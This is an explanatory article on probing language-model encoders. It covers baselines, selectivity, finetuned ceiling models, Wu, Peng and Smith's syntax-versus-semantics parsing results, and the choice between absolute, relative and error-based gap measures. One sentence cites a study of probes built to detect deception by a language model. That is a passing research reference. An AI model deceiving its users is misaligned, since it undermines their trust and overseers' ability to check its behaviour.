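# Using a finetuned model as the ceiling for probe scores

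## Why a probe score needs a reference point

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether some property of the input can be predicted from them. Probes are common in research on language models, where the property might be a word's part of speech or the tense of a sentence's main verb. A probe's score is hard to interpret alone. One way to give it a scale is to finetune the whole network on the same task and treat the finetuned network's score as a ceiling. The gap between the two scores is supposed to show how much of the task the network could already support before finetuning. Researchers also use other reference points, some below the probe's score and some above it, and the merits of this ceiling are easiest to see by comparison with them.

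### Encoders, probes and finetuning

An encoder is a network that turns an input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A pretrained encoder has already been trained on some other task, usually a broad one. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained mainly to guess hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, print the sentence "Soon she was running the office" with a part-of-speech tag under each word. BERT first looks up a stored vector for each word, and the one for "running" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT. Each layer computes a new vector for every word from all the vectors in the layer below, so after a few layers the vector at "running" also depends on "was" and "the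 office". Tagging the word correctly requires this context, because "running" is a verb here but a noun in "the running of the office".

To train a probe, a researcher passes tagged sentences through the encoder and saves the vector at each word from one chosen layer. These vectors are called frozen representations because the encoder's weights never change. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get one number per tag, then converts those numbers into probabilities. BERT's smaller version has 768 numbers per vector, and the Penn Treebank, the hand-annotated newspaper text that most English tagging studies use, has 45 tags. Training therefore adjusts only the probe's roughly 35,000 weights, compared with about 110 million in the encoder.

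The score comes from held-out data, meaning sentences not used in training. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) trained their part-of-speech probes on about 908,000 words and used another 40,000 to pick the best version of each probe. They reported accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly, on a further 54,000.

Finetuning starts from the same pretrained encoder and can use the same tagged sentences, with a similar small classifier on top. But the corrections also reach the encoder, so all 110 million weights can change. Afterwards the vector at "running" is no longer the one that pretraining produced. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify satellite images, says that a linear probe tests how much task-relevant information the pretrained features hold, while finetuning tests the model's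 capacity to adapt.

A low probe score may mean that the vectors lack the information or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. When detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe on ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT, scored 29.37, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.45. The linear probe's simplicity evidently explains much of its low score.

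### Is 87.8 high or low?

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) considers a hypothetical probing score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. The same number happens to appear twice in the earlier study by Belinkov and colleagues, with opposite meanings.

That study probed encoders from translation systems for part-of-speech tags and for a set of 66 semantic tags, which distinguish, for example, the "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" from the "herself" in "Sarah herself bought a book". As a lower reference, the researchers gave every word the tag it most often had in the training data. As an upper reference, they trained a separate model directly on the tagging task.

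| | Part of speech | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 91.95 | 82.00 |
| Probe | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Model trained directly on the task | 95.55 | 91.41 |

The part-of-speech probe in the table reads the English–Russian system's word vectors before any layer has mixed in context, and it scores lower than a lookup table. The semantic probe reads the first layer of the English–French system and scores almost six points above the lookup table and within four points of the dedicated model. For a third property, named entities, a score of 87.8 would be close to worthless. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses named-entity data in which 86.09 percent of the words have the same label, because most words are not part of a name, so always guessing that label would score 86.09.

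### Comparisons from below

A floor is a lower reference score, and the simplest one is the majority class, which gives every word the most common tag. Almost any probe will beat this floor on part of speech, where Elazar and colleagues put it at 13.22 percent with 45 fine-grained tags and 31.76 percent with 12 coarse ones. Giving each word its own most frequent tag sets a much higher floor, as the table shows. Belinkov and colleagues remark that some earlier probing results had looked good partly because they were compared with the majority class.

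Static word vectors make a more informative floor. They assign each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence, so a probe on them can use information about the word but not its context. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors, and reached 90.49 on the Penn Treebank. Probing the best layer of the smaller BERT gave 96.95. The difference of about 6.5 points is a fair first estimate of what BERT's vectors add to the static ones, though the two sets also differ in size and training text.

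Another reference point is the probe's score on an untrained encoder, a network with the same design and random weights. Zhang and Bowman found this floor surprisingly high. When the probe had all the available tagged text, the untrained network came within 3 points of their best language model on part of speech. With 1 percent of that text, it fell below the most-frequent-tag lookup. They attribute this to random layers scrambling the input without destroying it, so a probe with plenty of data can recover the neighbouring words and memorise which tags go with which combinations. To check this, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from the vector, and the untrained network outperformed every trained one. The floor therefore depends on how much labelled data the probe gets, and a value measured at one data size may not hold at another.

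The untrained encoder reveals a more general problem, that the probe itself may learn the task. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025), a probe can identify "walk" from its vector and label it a verb because it has learned that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

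On the first layer of ELMo, their linear probe scored 97.2 on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes have nearly the same accuracy on real tags, but the second could have scored high using very little from the encoder beyond the identity of the words. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

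*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because its control task assigns "love" a single fixed tag, noun or verb, when the English word can be either, which makes the task an odd substitute for tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Selectivity is also limited in scope because the random labels attach to words, so Aduah and Meyer had to use untrained encoders for whole-sentence properties. Researchers still rely on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to measure how decodable twelve properties are throughout the training of two language models.

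### Decodable and used

If a probe scores above all these floors and is also selective, the property is decodable from the vectors. But the probe cannot show whether the model uses that property to produce its output, because a researcher attached the probe afterwards.

Elazar and colleagues deleted information from BERT's vectors to test whether the model used it. They trained linear classifiers to predict a property from the vectors, removed the directions those classifiers relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat the majority class. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowered its accuracy from 94.12 to 12.31 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.47 percent. A probe could also find the beginnings of phrases with 85.12 percent accuracy, against 59.25 percent for the majority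 class, but removing that information changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.00 to 94.21 percent. When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's pretraining, the same removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original procedure and found the same overall pattern.

An unchanged score after deletion is weaker evidence than a collapse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way. It also lists "the model uses P" among the claims that probing alone cannot support.

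Larger and more recent models show the separation too. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how pairs of shapes were related, for example whether two lines were parallel. On a scale from 0 to 1, linear probes on the frozen models scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers to the same items scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Part of that failure may come from the format, since the researchers read each answer off the first token of the label and gave no worked examples.

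### Comparisons from above

A floor helps to show what the encoder contributes, while an upper reference, which Belinkov calls a skyline, helps to show how much better a predictor could do. Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, and a dedicated model that learns the task from the raw input rather than from frozen vectors, though each has a weakness.

Whether human performance limits a probe's score depends on how the test got its labels. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) took many of its labels from an automatic parser. To estimate the human bound, a linguist checked 200 sentences per task and counted how often the parser was right. For the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural), the bound was 88.0, but a probe on one of the paper's encoders scored 95.1. That encoder had learned to reproduce the same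 parser's output, and Conneau and colleagues concluded that it had picked up the parser's mistakes along with its grammar.

The best published result on a task depends on who has worked on it and what methods they used. For part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, Liu and colleagues cite a best result of 97.96. This is one point above their probe on BERT, so it looks like a reasonable ceiling. For the semantic role of prepositions, the best published result was 66.89, but the BERT probe reached 79.61. Their published figures excluded systems built on pretrained encoders, so the "upper" reference for this less studied task was an older and weaker method.

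A dedicated model is at least trained for the task on the researcher's own data. Belinkov and colleagues trained the one in the table above, which scores 95.55 on part of speech, as a translation-style network that turns words directly into tags. But it started from scratch, whereas the encoder under study had already been trained on two million translated sentences. A linear probe on BERT scores higher than 95.55 on the same treebank, though the set-ups are not identical. Some studies use another kind of skyline that leaves the encoder frozen. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which studies probes that detect deception by a language model, uses a probe trained on examples from the evaluation dataset itself as its upper reference.

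The finetuned copy of the encoder belongs with the dedicated models, since it too learns the task without the frozen restriction. A fully finetuned model used as a reference point in this way is called a ceiling model, and it avoids most of the mismatches that affect the other skylines. It has the same architecture as the probed encoder, starts from the same pretrained weights, trains on the same labelled sentences, and is scored on the same held-out test. If a probe on BERT tags 96.95 percent of words correctly and a finetuned BERT does better, a difference in architecture or pretraining text cannot be the reason. The main difference is that finetuning could change the encoder's weights. A ceiling model is also available for any task with labelled data, even if nobody has measured human accuracy or published a strong result on it.

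In 2021, Wu, Peng and Smith compared their probes with finetuned versions of the same encoders and reported how far the probes fell short. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) also uses full finetuning as the upper bound for each model size, with a randomly initialised network as the floor.

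## How the finetuned ceiling comparison is run

Wu, Peng and Smith (2021), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, asked whether pretraining gives language models as much access to a sentence's meaning as to its grammar. Most earlier probing work had concentrated on grammar, and the few studies that also tested meaning had tended to find weaker results there. Wu and colleagues expected to see the same pattern and tested for it with two parsing tasks, in which a model has to work out the structure of a whole sentence. Their procedure has five steps:

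1. Choose an annotated dataset that turns the property of interest into something a model can predict.
2. Take a pretrained encoder.
3. Train a ceiling model on the dataset, finetuning the encoder along with the classifier on top.
4. Train a linear probe on the same dataset, keeping the encoder frozen.
5. Score both models on held-out sentences and compare them.

The ceiling and the probe don't interact, so a researcher can train them in either order. Wu and colleagues describe the ceiling as a proxy for "the best performance one can get with the pretrained representations". They want the probe to have little capacity of its own, so that its score can be attributed to pretraining.

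### One sentence parsed two ways

Both tasks use dependencies, which are labelled arrows, or arcs, from a head word to a word that depends on it. The syntactic task uses the Penn Treebank, converted to the Stanford dependencies format. In this format, arcs mark grammatical relations such as subject and modifier, and they form a tree, so every word except the root has exactly one head.

The semantic task uses a format called DM, whose arcs connect a word for a property, action or relation to the words for the things it applies to. A word in DM can have several heads or none. *Who Did What to Whom?* (Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues, 2012) compares these formats and several others on a newspaper sentence that begins "A similar technique is almost impossible to apply to other crops" and then names three. The table gives the heads of the sentence's first eight words.

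| Word | Head in Stanford dependencies | Heads in DM |
|---|---|---|
| A | technique (determiner) | none |
| similar | technique (adjectival modifier) | none |
| technique | impossible (subject) | a, similar, apply |
| is | impossible (copula) | none |
| almost | impossible (adverbial modifier) | none (top of the graph) |
| impossible | none (root of the tree) | almost |
| to | apply (auxiliary) | none |
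| apply | impossible (general dependent) | impossible |

The important row is "technique". The syntactic tree records it only as the subject of "is almost impossible". But the technique is also what somebody would apply, and DM shows this with an arc from "apply" to "technique". Four words separate the two, and the syntactic tree doesn't connect them directly. DM also reverses the arcs for "a" and "similar", because it treats them as adding information about the technique, and it leaves out "is" and "to" as words with no meaning of their own here.

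Ivanova and colleagues count 19 arcs for the full sentence in the basic Stanford format and 11 in DM. Only three arcs are the same in both when labels are ignored, including the one from "impossible" to "apply". A model that has learned the syntactic tree therefore still has to infer most of the DM graph.

The DM data come from a parsing competition that Oepen, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2015) describe in *SemEval 2015 Task 18*. They derived the graphs from DeepBank, a manual re-annotation of *Wall Street Journal* text based on a hand-written grammar of English. The graphs use 59 labels, and only about 2 percent of the graphs are trees. About 23 percent of the tokens (words and punctuation marks) have no arcs, and about 27 percent of the graph nodes have more than one head.

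The Penn Treebank sentences are also *Wall Street Journal* text, so the two tasks share a genre. They are also similar in size. For syntax, Wu and colleagues trained on 39,832 sentences and tested on 2,416. For semantics, they trained on 33,964 and tested on 1,410. The two sentence sets are not identical, partly because DeepBank has no analysis for about 11 percent of the *Journal* sentences it covers, and the competition dropped those.

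### How the parses are scored

The usual measure for syntactic trees is the labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words for which the parser chose both the correct head and the correct label. If a parser made "technique" depend on "is", or correctly made it depend on "impossible" but labelled it a modifier, "technique" would count as wrong.

LAS does not suit DM, where a word can have three heads or none, so the semantic task uses labelled F1. Precision is the share of the parser's arcs that are correct, including the label, and recall is the share of the true arcs that the parser found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. The competition's scoring also counts the choice of top word as an arc, so the example sentence has 12. If a parser proposed 10 arcs for that sentence and 9 were correct, its precision would be 90 percent, its recall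 75 percent and its F1 about 82 percent.

Wu and colleagues also report exact match, the percentage of sentences whose entire parse is correct. The labelled version requires every arc and label to be right, and the unlabelled version ignores the labels. Exact match is much stricter, since a single mistake in a twenty-word sentence makes the whole sentence count as wrong.

### What the ceiling has that the probe lacks

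Both models adapt a parser by Dozat and Manning (2016), from *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*. The parser gives a score to every possible pair of head and dependent. In the original version, a recurrent network produces a vector for each word, and small hidden layers then make separate versions of that vector for the word's possible role as a head and as a dependent. Writing h for the head version of one word and d for the dependent version of another, the score for an arc between them is

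score = hᵀUd + hᵀu

where U is a learned table of weights and u a learned vector. The first term measures how well this particular head and dependent go together, and the second how likely the head is to have any dependents. A similar classifier then picks a label for each arc.

Dozat and Manning added the hidden layers because the parser uses each word's vector for many decisions. It uses the vector for "apply" to find the word's head, find all its dependents, rule out every other word, and label the arcs. The hidden layers can remove information irrelevant to one decision before the classifier computes its score.

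*Simpler but More Accurate Semantic Dependency Parsing* (Dozat and Manning, 2018) extends the parser from trees to graphs with two small changes. It trains the parser to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair of words, instead of choosing one head per word. It also drops the algorithm that assembles the scores into a tree and keeps every arc with a positive score.

For the ceiling, Wu and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with RoBERTa or BERT and finetuned that model. RoBERTa, released in 2019, has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained longer on more text. They used its base version, with 125 million parameters, and its large version, with 355 million, both pretrained on the same data. The ceiling model keeps the hidden layers between the encoder and the classifier, which produce vectors of 512 numbers for scoring arcs and vectors of 128 for choosing labels.

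For the probe, they froze the encoder and removed the hidden layers, so the classifiers work directly on the encoder's vectors. These two changes distinguish the probe from the ceiling. Wu and colleagues call the probe linear, but the arc score multiplies numbers from one word's vector by numbers from another's, so it is linear in each vector separately but not in the two together. Dozat and Manning describe such classifiers as generalisations of linear ones.

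Both models use the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm to find the highest-scoring tree in the syntactic task, but predict each arc independently in the semantic task. Requiring a tree can compensate for some of a syntactic parser's bad scores, since it rules out loops and gives every word exactly one head, but the semantic probe has no such constraint.

Every model was trained with the same settings, which were 10 passes over the data, batches of 8 sentences, the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00002, a typical value for finetuning. Wu and colleagues did not tune any settings for the probing experiments. They trained each RoBERTa model three times with different random seeds, which affect things like the starting weights of the new layers, and reported the average. For BERT they used only one seed.

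### The scores

| Encoder and measure | Syntax: ceiling | Syntax: probe | Semantics: ceiling | Semantics: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, LAS or F1 | 95.2 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, labelled exact match | 50.3 | 13.9 | 48.5 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, LAS or F1 | 95.3 | 77.7 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, labelled exact match | 51.9 | 11.8 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| BERT-base, LAS or F1 | 94.6 | 81.0 | 93.6 | 70.4 |
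| BERT-base, labelled exact match | 48.6 | 12.8 | 43.0 | 3.6 |

With RoBERTa-base, the probe falls 13.5 points short of the ceiling on syntax and 23.5 points short on semantics. The semantic shortfall is also larger than the syntactic one for RoBERTa-large and BERT, and on exact match. Variation between seeds cannot explain a difference this large, since the standard deviations for RoBERTa's LAS and F1 scores are 0.2 or less.

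Wu and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores across the two tasks, which use different measures, and prefer to compare each probe with its own ceiling. Here the two ceilings are only about a point apart, so the probe scores alone would have given the same ranking. The finetuned encoders do almost as well on DM as on syntax, which makes it much less likely that the probes do worse on DM because its graphs are harder to predict or less consistently annotated. Without the ceilings, a reader could reasonably suspect either explanation.

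The ceilings are also good parsers by the standards of the time. Dozat and Manning's original parser scored 94.08 LAS on the Penn Treebank with Stanford dependencies, and the best version of their semantic parser scored 93.7 F1 on DM. Those parsers had no pretrained encoder, only static word vectors and extra inputs such as part-of-speech tags. So a network that learns from the labelled sentences can score within about a point of finetuned RoBERTa, and far above either probe, with very little help from pretraining.

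Unlabelled exact match, which ignores labels, gives some idea of where the probes go wrong. RoBERTa-base's syntactic ceiling rises from 50.3 to 63.3 on this metric, so many of its imperfect parses have the right structure but at least one wrong label. The syntactic probe rises only from 13.9 to 17.0 and the semantic probe from 3.1 to 3.8, so nearly all the sentences they fail on contain at least one wrong arc.

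Surprisingly, RoBERTa-large's probes score 4.0 points lower on syntax and 3.0 points lower on semantics than the base model's, even though its ceilings are slightly higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger pretrained representations do not necessarily offer better structural information for other models to use. That is reasonable if it refers to information a linear probe can use under these training settings. But the larger encoder could hold just as much information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to extract, and its finetuned scores show no sign of a loss.

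### "To the surface"

Wu and colleagues conclude that both encoders bring syntactic dependencies "to the surface" more effectively than predicate-argument semantics (who did what to whom), which DM encodes. They first describe the comparison in the fifth step as estimating how far the pretrained model "already knows" the task, then correct this to how far it brings relevant features to the surface for the probe to use.

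The correction matters because a linear probe can miss information that the vectors contain. The paper does not always allow for this. A note on the results says that a smaller difference means the pretrained model "already encodes" more relevant content, which is a claim about what the vectors contain. The abstract says without qualification that semantics "is not brought to the surface", although the probe on RoBERTa-base reached an F1 of 70.7. The scores best support the comparative claim that syntax is easier to extract than semantics.

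DM is also just one way to write down meaning. Wu and colleagues mention that preliminary experiments with three other semantic graph formats had similar results, but they do not report the scores.

### Supplying the semantics directly

If pretraining leaves this kind of semantics hard to access, giving it to the model explicitly might improve performance on tasks that require understanding. Wu and colleagues tested this with their method, semantics-infused finetuning (SIFT). An existing parser produces a DM graph for the input sentence, and RoBERTa produces a vector for each word. A graph network then updates each word's vector using the vectors of the words it has arcs to or from, with different weights for each type of arc. After two rounds, the model combines the word vectors into one and classifies the sentence. Training updates RoBERTa and the graph network together.

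The evaluation of SIFT used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, including judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The baseline was RoBERTa finetuned in the ordinary way. A control used the same method with syntactic graphs in place of the semantic ones, to check that any benefit came from the semantics rather than from having any graph.

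| Average GLUE score | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| With syntactic graphs | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| With semantic graphs (SIFT) | 87.0 | 89.3 |

Semantic graphs added 0.6 points on average at both sizes, while syntactic graphs added 0.3 and 0.4. The probing result predicts this order, since a model should gain less from information it can already reach easily. Some of the more detailed results also fit this prediction. On a diagnostic set of entailment questions, SIFT improved RoBERTa-base on predicate-argument structure (43.5 to 44.6) and logic (36.2 to 38.3), but made it worse on word meaning and world knowledge, which DM graphs do not contain. SIFT also helped more when there was little training data, raising accuracy on the largest entailment task by 2.6 points with 392 examples, compared with 0.2 points with all 392,000. However, Wu and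 colleagues did not run the syntactic control in either test, so the improvements may not be specific to semantics.

Still, the support for the probing result is fairly weak, because the advantage of semantic over syntactic graphs is only 0.3 points on RoBERTa-base and 0.2 on RoBERTa-large. About half of the advantage on the base model comes from one task, CoLA, where SIFT scored 64.8 and the syntactic control 63.5. Wu and colleagues warn in the instructions published with their code that CoLA results vary a lot and that anything from 62 to 66 is probably normal. CoLA also tests whether sentences are acceptable English, where one would expect syntax to help more than semantics. On RoBERTa-large, the CoLA advantage shrinks to 0.1 points, and the largest advantage is 1.0 point on RTE, an entailment task. The RTE development set has 278 examples, so one point is about three answers.

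The two experiments also measure different things. The probe tests what a simple classifier can get from frozen vectors, whereas finetuning could change the vectors of every model in the GLUE experiment, including the baseline. A model could therefore do badly on the probe and still use semantics well once finetuned. The syntactic graphs used as a control also came from a different annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies, so they differ somewhat from the structures that the syntactic probe had to predict.

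RoBERTa-large's semantic probe fell further below the ceiling than the base model's. If that shortfall measured how much a model needs explicit semantics, the large model should have gained more from SIFT, but both models gained 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues take the equal gains as a sign that the larger model brought out little more semantic information than the base model. The probe results also show no improvement with size, but they show a decline, which the equal gains do not. The large model started from a higher baseline, which may have left it less room to gain.

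## Absolute and relative differences between probe and ceiling

Wu and colleagues report how far each probe falls short of its ceiling in two ways. If P is the probe's score and C is the ceiling's score,

absolute difference = P − C

relative difference = (P − C) / C = P/C − 1

The absolute and relative differences are both negative when the probe scores lower than the ceiling. "Absolute" here means that the difference isn't divided by the ceiling, so the minus sign stays. For RoBERTa-base on syntax, the probe scores 81.7 and the ceiling is 95.2, so the absolute difference is −13.5 points and the relative difference is −14.2 percent. On semantics, the scores are 70.7 and 94.2, so the differences are −23.5 points and −24.9 percent. Without the minus sign, the percentage is called the relative drop.

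The percentage depends on which score is the denominator. The syntactic probe scores 81.7 and the ceiling 95.2, a difference of 13.5 points, which is 14.2 percent of the ceiling's score but 16.5 percent of the probe's. Another table in the same paper compares SIFT with ordinary finetuning, and its percentages match division by SIFT's score rather than the baseline's, so it is worth checking the arithmetic before comparing percentages from different tables.

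### What each measure assumes

In absolute terms, a drop from a ceiling of 95 to a probe score of 85 is as large as a drop from 50 to 40, because both are 10 points. The relative difference divides the drop by the ceiling, so the drop from 50 to 40 is 20 percent, as large as a drop from 95 to 76.

Dividing by the ceiling makes most sense if probe scores are proportional to ceiling scores, other things being equal. In the statistical guide *Ratios*, Franz (2007) explains that a ratio presupposes a straight-line relationship through zero. In Franz's medical example, the volume of blood that the heart pumps per beat rises linearly with body weight, but the line does not pass through zero. A medical standard based on the average ratio of the two therefore put the average light person above normal and the average heavy person below it.

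Probes can have the same problem. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, so that guessing scores 50, and a probe always gains half as many points over guessing as the ceiling does. If the ceiling is 90, the probe scores 70, a drop of 22 percent. If the ceiling is 60, it scores 55, a drop of 8 percent. The probe looks better in the second case just because the ceiling is lower. Correcting both scores for chance would remove this distortion.

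### When the two measures disagree

The table gives the published differences for the standard parsing scores and for exact match without labels.

| Encoder and measure | Syntax: absolute | Syntax: relative | Semantics: absolute | Semantics: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, LAS or F1 | −13.5 | −14.2% | −23.5 | −24.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, LAS or F1 | −17.6 | −18.5% | −26.7 | −28.3% |
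| BERT-base, LAS or F1 | −13.6 | −14.4% | −23.2 | −24.8% |
| RoBERTa-base, unlabelled exact match | −46.3 | −73.2% | −48.8 | −92.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, unlabelled exact match | −50.2 | −77.4% | −50.0 | −93.9% |
| BERT-base, unlabelled exact match | −44.7 | −74.1% | −42.0 | −91.5% |

The choice between absolute and relative differences hardly matters in the first three rows, because the ceilings for the two tasks are about a point apart, but it does matter for unlabelled exact match. There, RoBERTa-large's absolute differences are practically equal for the two tasks, while its relative drop is 16.5 points larger for semantics. For BERT-base, the absolute difference is larger for syntax but the relative difference is larger for semantics. Wu and colleagues are referring to relative differences when they write that the semantic shortfall is larger on every metric, which would be false of the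 absolute differences.

BERT-base's ceilings explain the reversal. On this metric the finetuned model scores 60.3 on syntax but only 45.9 on semantics, and the probes score 15.7 and 3.9. Even a semantic probe that got every sentence wrong would have fallen only 45.9 points short, barely more than the syntactic probe's 44.7, so the absolute difference could hardly have been larger for semantics. The relative difference is not very informative here either, since a probe that scores 3.9 is more than 90 percent below any ceiling above 39. When a probe fails on nearly every sentence, the absolute difference is close to the ceiling score and the relative difference is close to −100 percent, whatever the encoder contains.

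The BERT-base reversal also comes from a single seed. Across RoBERTa-base's three seeds, the corresponding absolute differences have standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 points, so chance could explain much of the 2.7-point reversal, though probably not all of it.

### Counting errors instead

A third option is to compare how often the models are wrong. If scores run from 0 to 100, the probe's error rate is 100 − P and the ceiling's is 100 − C, and there are two natural ways to compare them:

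error ratio = (100 − P) / (100 − C)

share of the probe's errors removed by finetuning = (C − P) / (100 − P)

On syntax, RoBERTa-base's probe gets 18.3 percent of words wrong and its ceiling 4.8 percent. The probe makes 3.8 times as many errors, and finetuning removes 74 percent of them. On semantics the figures are 29.3 and 5.8, so the ratio is 5.1 and the share is 80 percent. (F1 is not a simple percentage of correct items, but 100 − F1 is still an error rate: if one counts the true arcs and the parser's arcs together, it is the percentage without a match.)

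The same 13.5-point gap on syntax is thus a 14 percent drop in correct words or a 74 percent cut in errors, because the denominator is 95.2 in one case and 18.3 in the other. The contrast is larger near the top of a scale. *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025) reports that gradually freezing layers during training raised the area under a curve, a score with a maximum of 100, from 94.43 with full finetuning to 96.78. The gain is 2.5 percent of the baseline score, but it removes 42 percent of the baseline's distance from a perfect score.

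Error-based measures can also change whether syntax or semantics has the larger shortfall. On unlabelled exact match, finetuning removes 56 percent of the errors of RoBERTa-base's syntactic probe and 51 percent of those of its semantic probe. By this measure the shortfall is larger for syntax, although both the absolute and the relative difference are larger for semantics. The other two encoders show the same pattern, with 59 percent for syntax and 52 percent for semantics in RoBERTa-large, and 53 and 44 percent in BERT-base.

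Medical statisticians are familiar with this problem. In a 1958 paper, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps noted that a treatment's benefit can look very different as a percentage increase in survivors than as a percentage decrease in deaths (discussed in Huitfeldt 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). She argued that a benefit should be measured relative to the number of people who would otherwise have died, because they are the people a beneficial treatment acts on, and a harm relative to the number who would otherwise have lived. For example, if a vaccine never causes polio, the percentage decrease in polio cases is the share of people it protects among those who would otherwise have had polio. The percentage increase in people without polio does not correspond to the share of any group.

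In probing, Sheps's rule allows two measures, depending on which model is the starting point. If finetuning the probed model is the treatment, it acts on the words that the probe gets wrong, so the right measure is the share of errors removed, which is 74 percent. If freezing the ceiling model's encoder is a harm, it acts on the words that the ceiling gets right, so the right measure is the ordinary relative drop, which is 14 percent.

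Both interpretations assume that the ceiling gets right every word that the probe gets right. A probing study can test this assumption because both models parse the same sentences, whereas a medical trial cannot test the equivalent one because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. If the probe gets one word in 100 right that the ceiling gets wrong, and still ends up 13.5 words per 100 behind, it must miss 14.5 words that the ceiling gets right. That is 15.2 percent of the ceiling's correct words instead of 14.2 percent.

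Sheps's approach has a further justification in medicine. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, show that under certain biological conditions the recommended measure stays the same in groups of patients with different risks. To make a similar argument for probes, one would have to show that one of the measures stays constant across tasks when pretraining has made the properties equally accessible. Wu and colleagues do not make this argument for either of their measures.

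### The same models on different metrics

RoBERTa-base's syntactic probe is 14 percent below its ceiling on LAS but 72 percent below it on labelled exact match. Most of this discrepancy arises because exact match requires every decision in a sentence to be right. Suppose parsing a sentence takes 20 decisions, each right or wrong independently of the others. If the ceiling is right on 98 percent of decisions and the probe on 93 percent, they get the whole sentence right with probabilities 0.98²⁰ = 0.668 and 0.93²⁰ = 0.234. The relative drop is 5 percent for single decisions and 65 percent for whole sentences. In general, for n decisions with probe accuracy p and ceiling accuracy c, the relative difference on exact match is (p/c)ⁿ − 1.

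| Decisions per sentence | Ceiling | Probe | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 93.0 | −5.0 | −5% |
| 5 | 90.4 | 69.6 | −20.8 | −23% |
| 20 | 66.8 | 23.4 | −43.3 | −65% |
| 40 | 44.6 | 5.5 | −39.1 | −88% |
| 100 | 13.3 | 0.1 | −13.2 | −99% |

Each model's accuracy on single decisions is the same in every row. As sentences get longer, the relative drop grows towards 100 percent, while the absolute difference grows and then shrinks as both models' scores approach zero.

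In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the same formula to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. When an answer counted only if every digit was correct, scores on long answers stayed near zero and then jumped. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for a sudden jump in the scores of 19 models on multi-step problems, where an error at one step carries over to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested.

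Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, and the parsing results confirm this. With 20-word sentences and independent errors, RoBERTa-base's LAS scores of 95.2 and 81.7 would imply labelled exact match scores of 37 and 2, a drop of 95 percent. The actual scores are 50.3 and 13.9, a drop of 72 percent. Real sentences vary in length, and short ones are easier to get entirely right. Errors also tend to cluster in hard sentences. Both effects raise the probe's score proportionally more than the ceiling's, so exact match still exaggerates the shortfall a great deal, but less than the formula suggests.

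Exact match is the right metric if a parse with any mistake is useless. Scores for single decisions are usually better for judging how accessible a property is, because they depend less on sentence length.

### Log loss and metrics with an arbitrary zero

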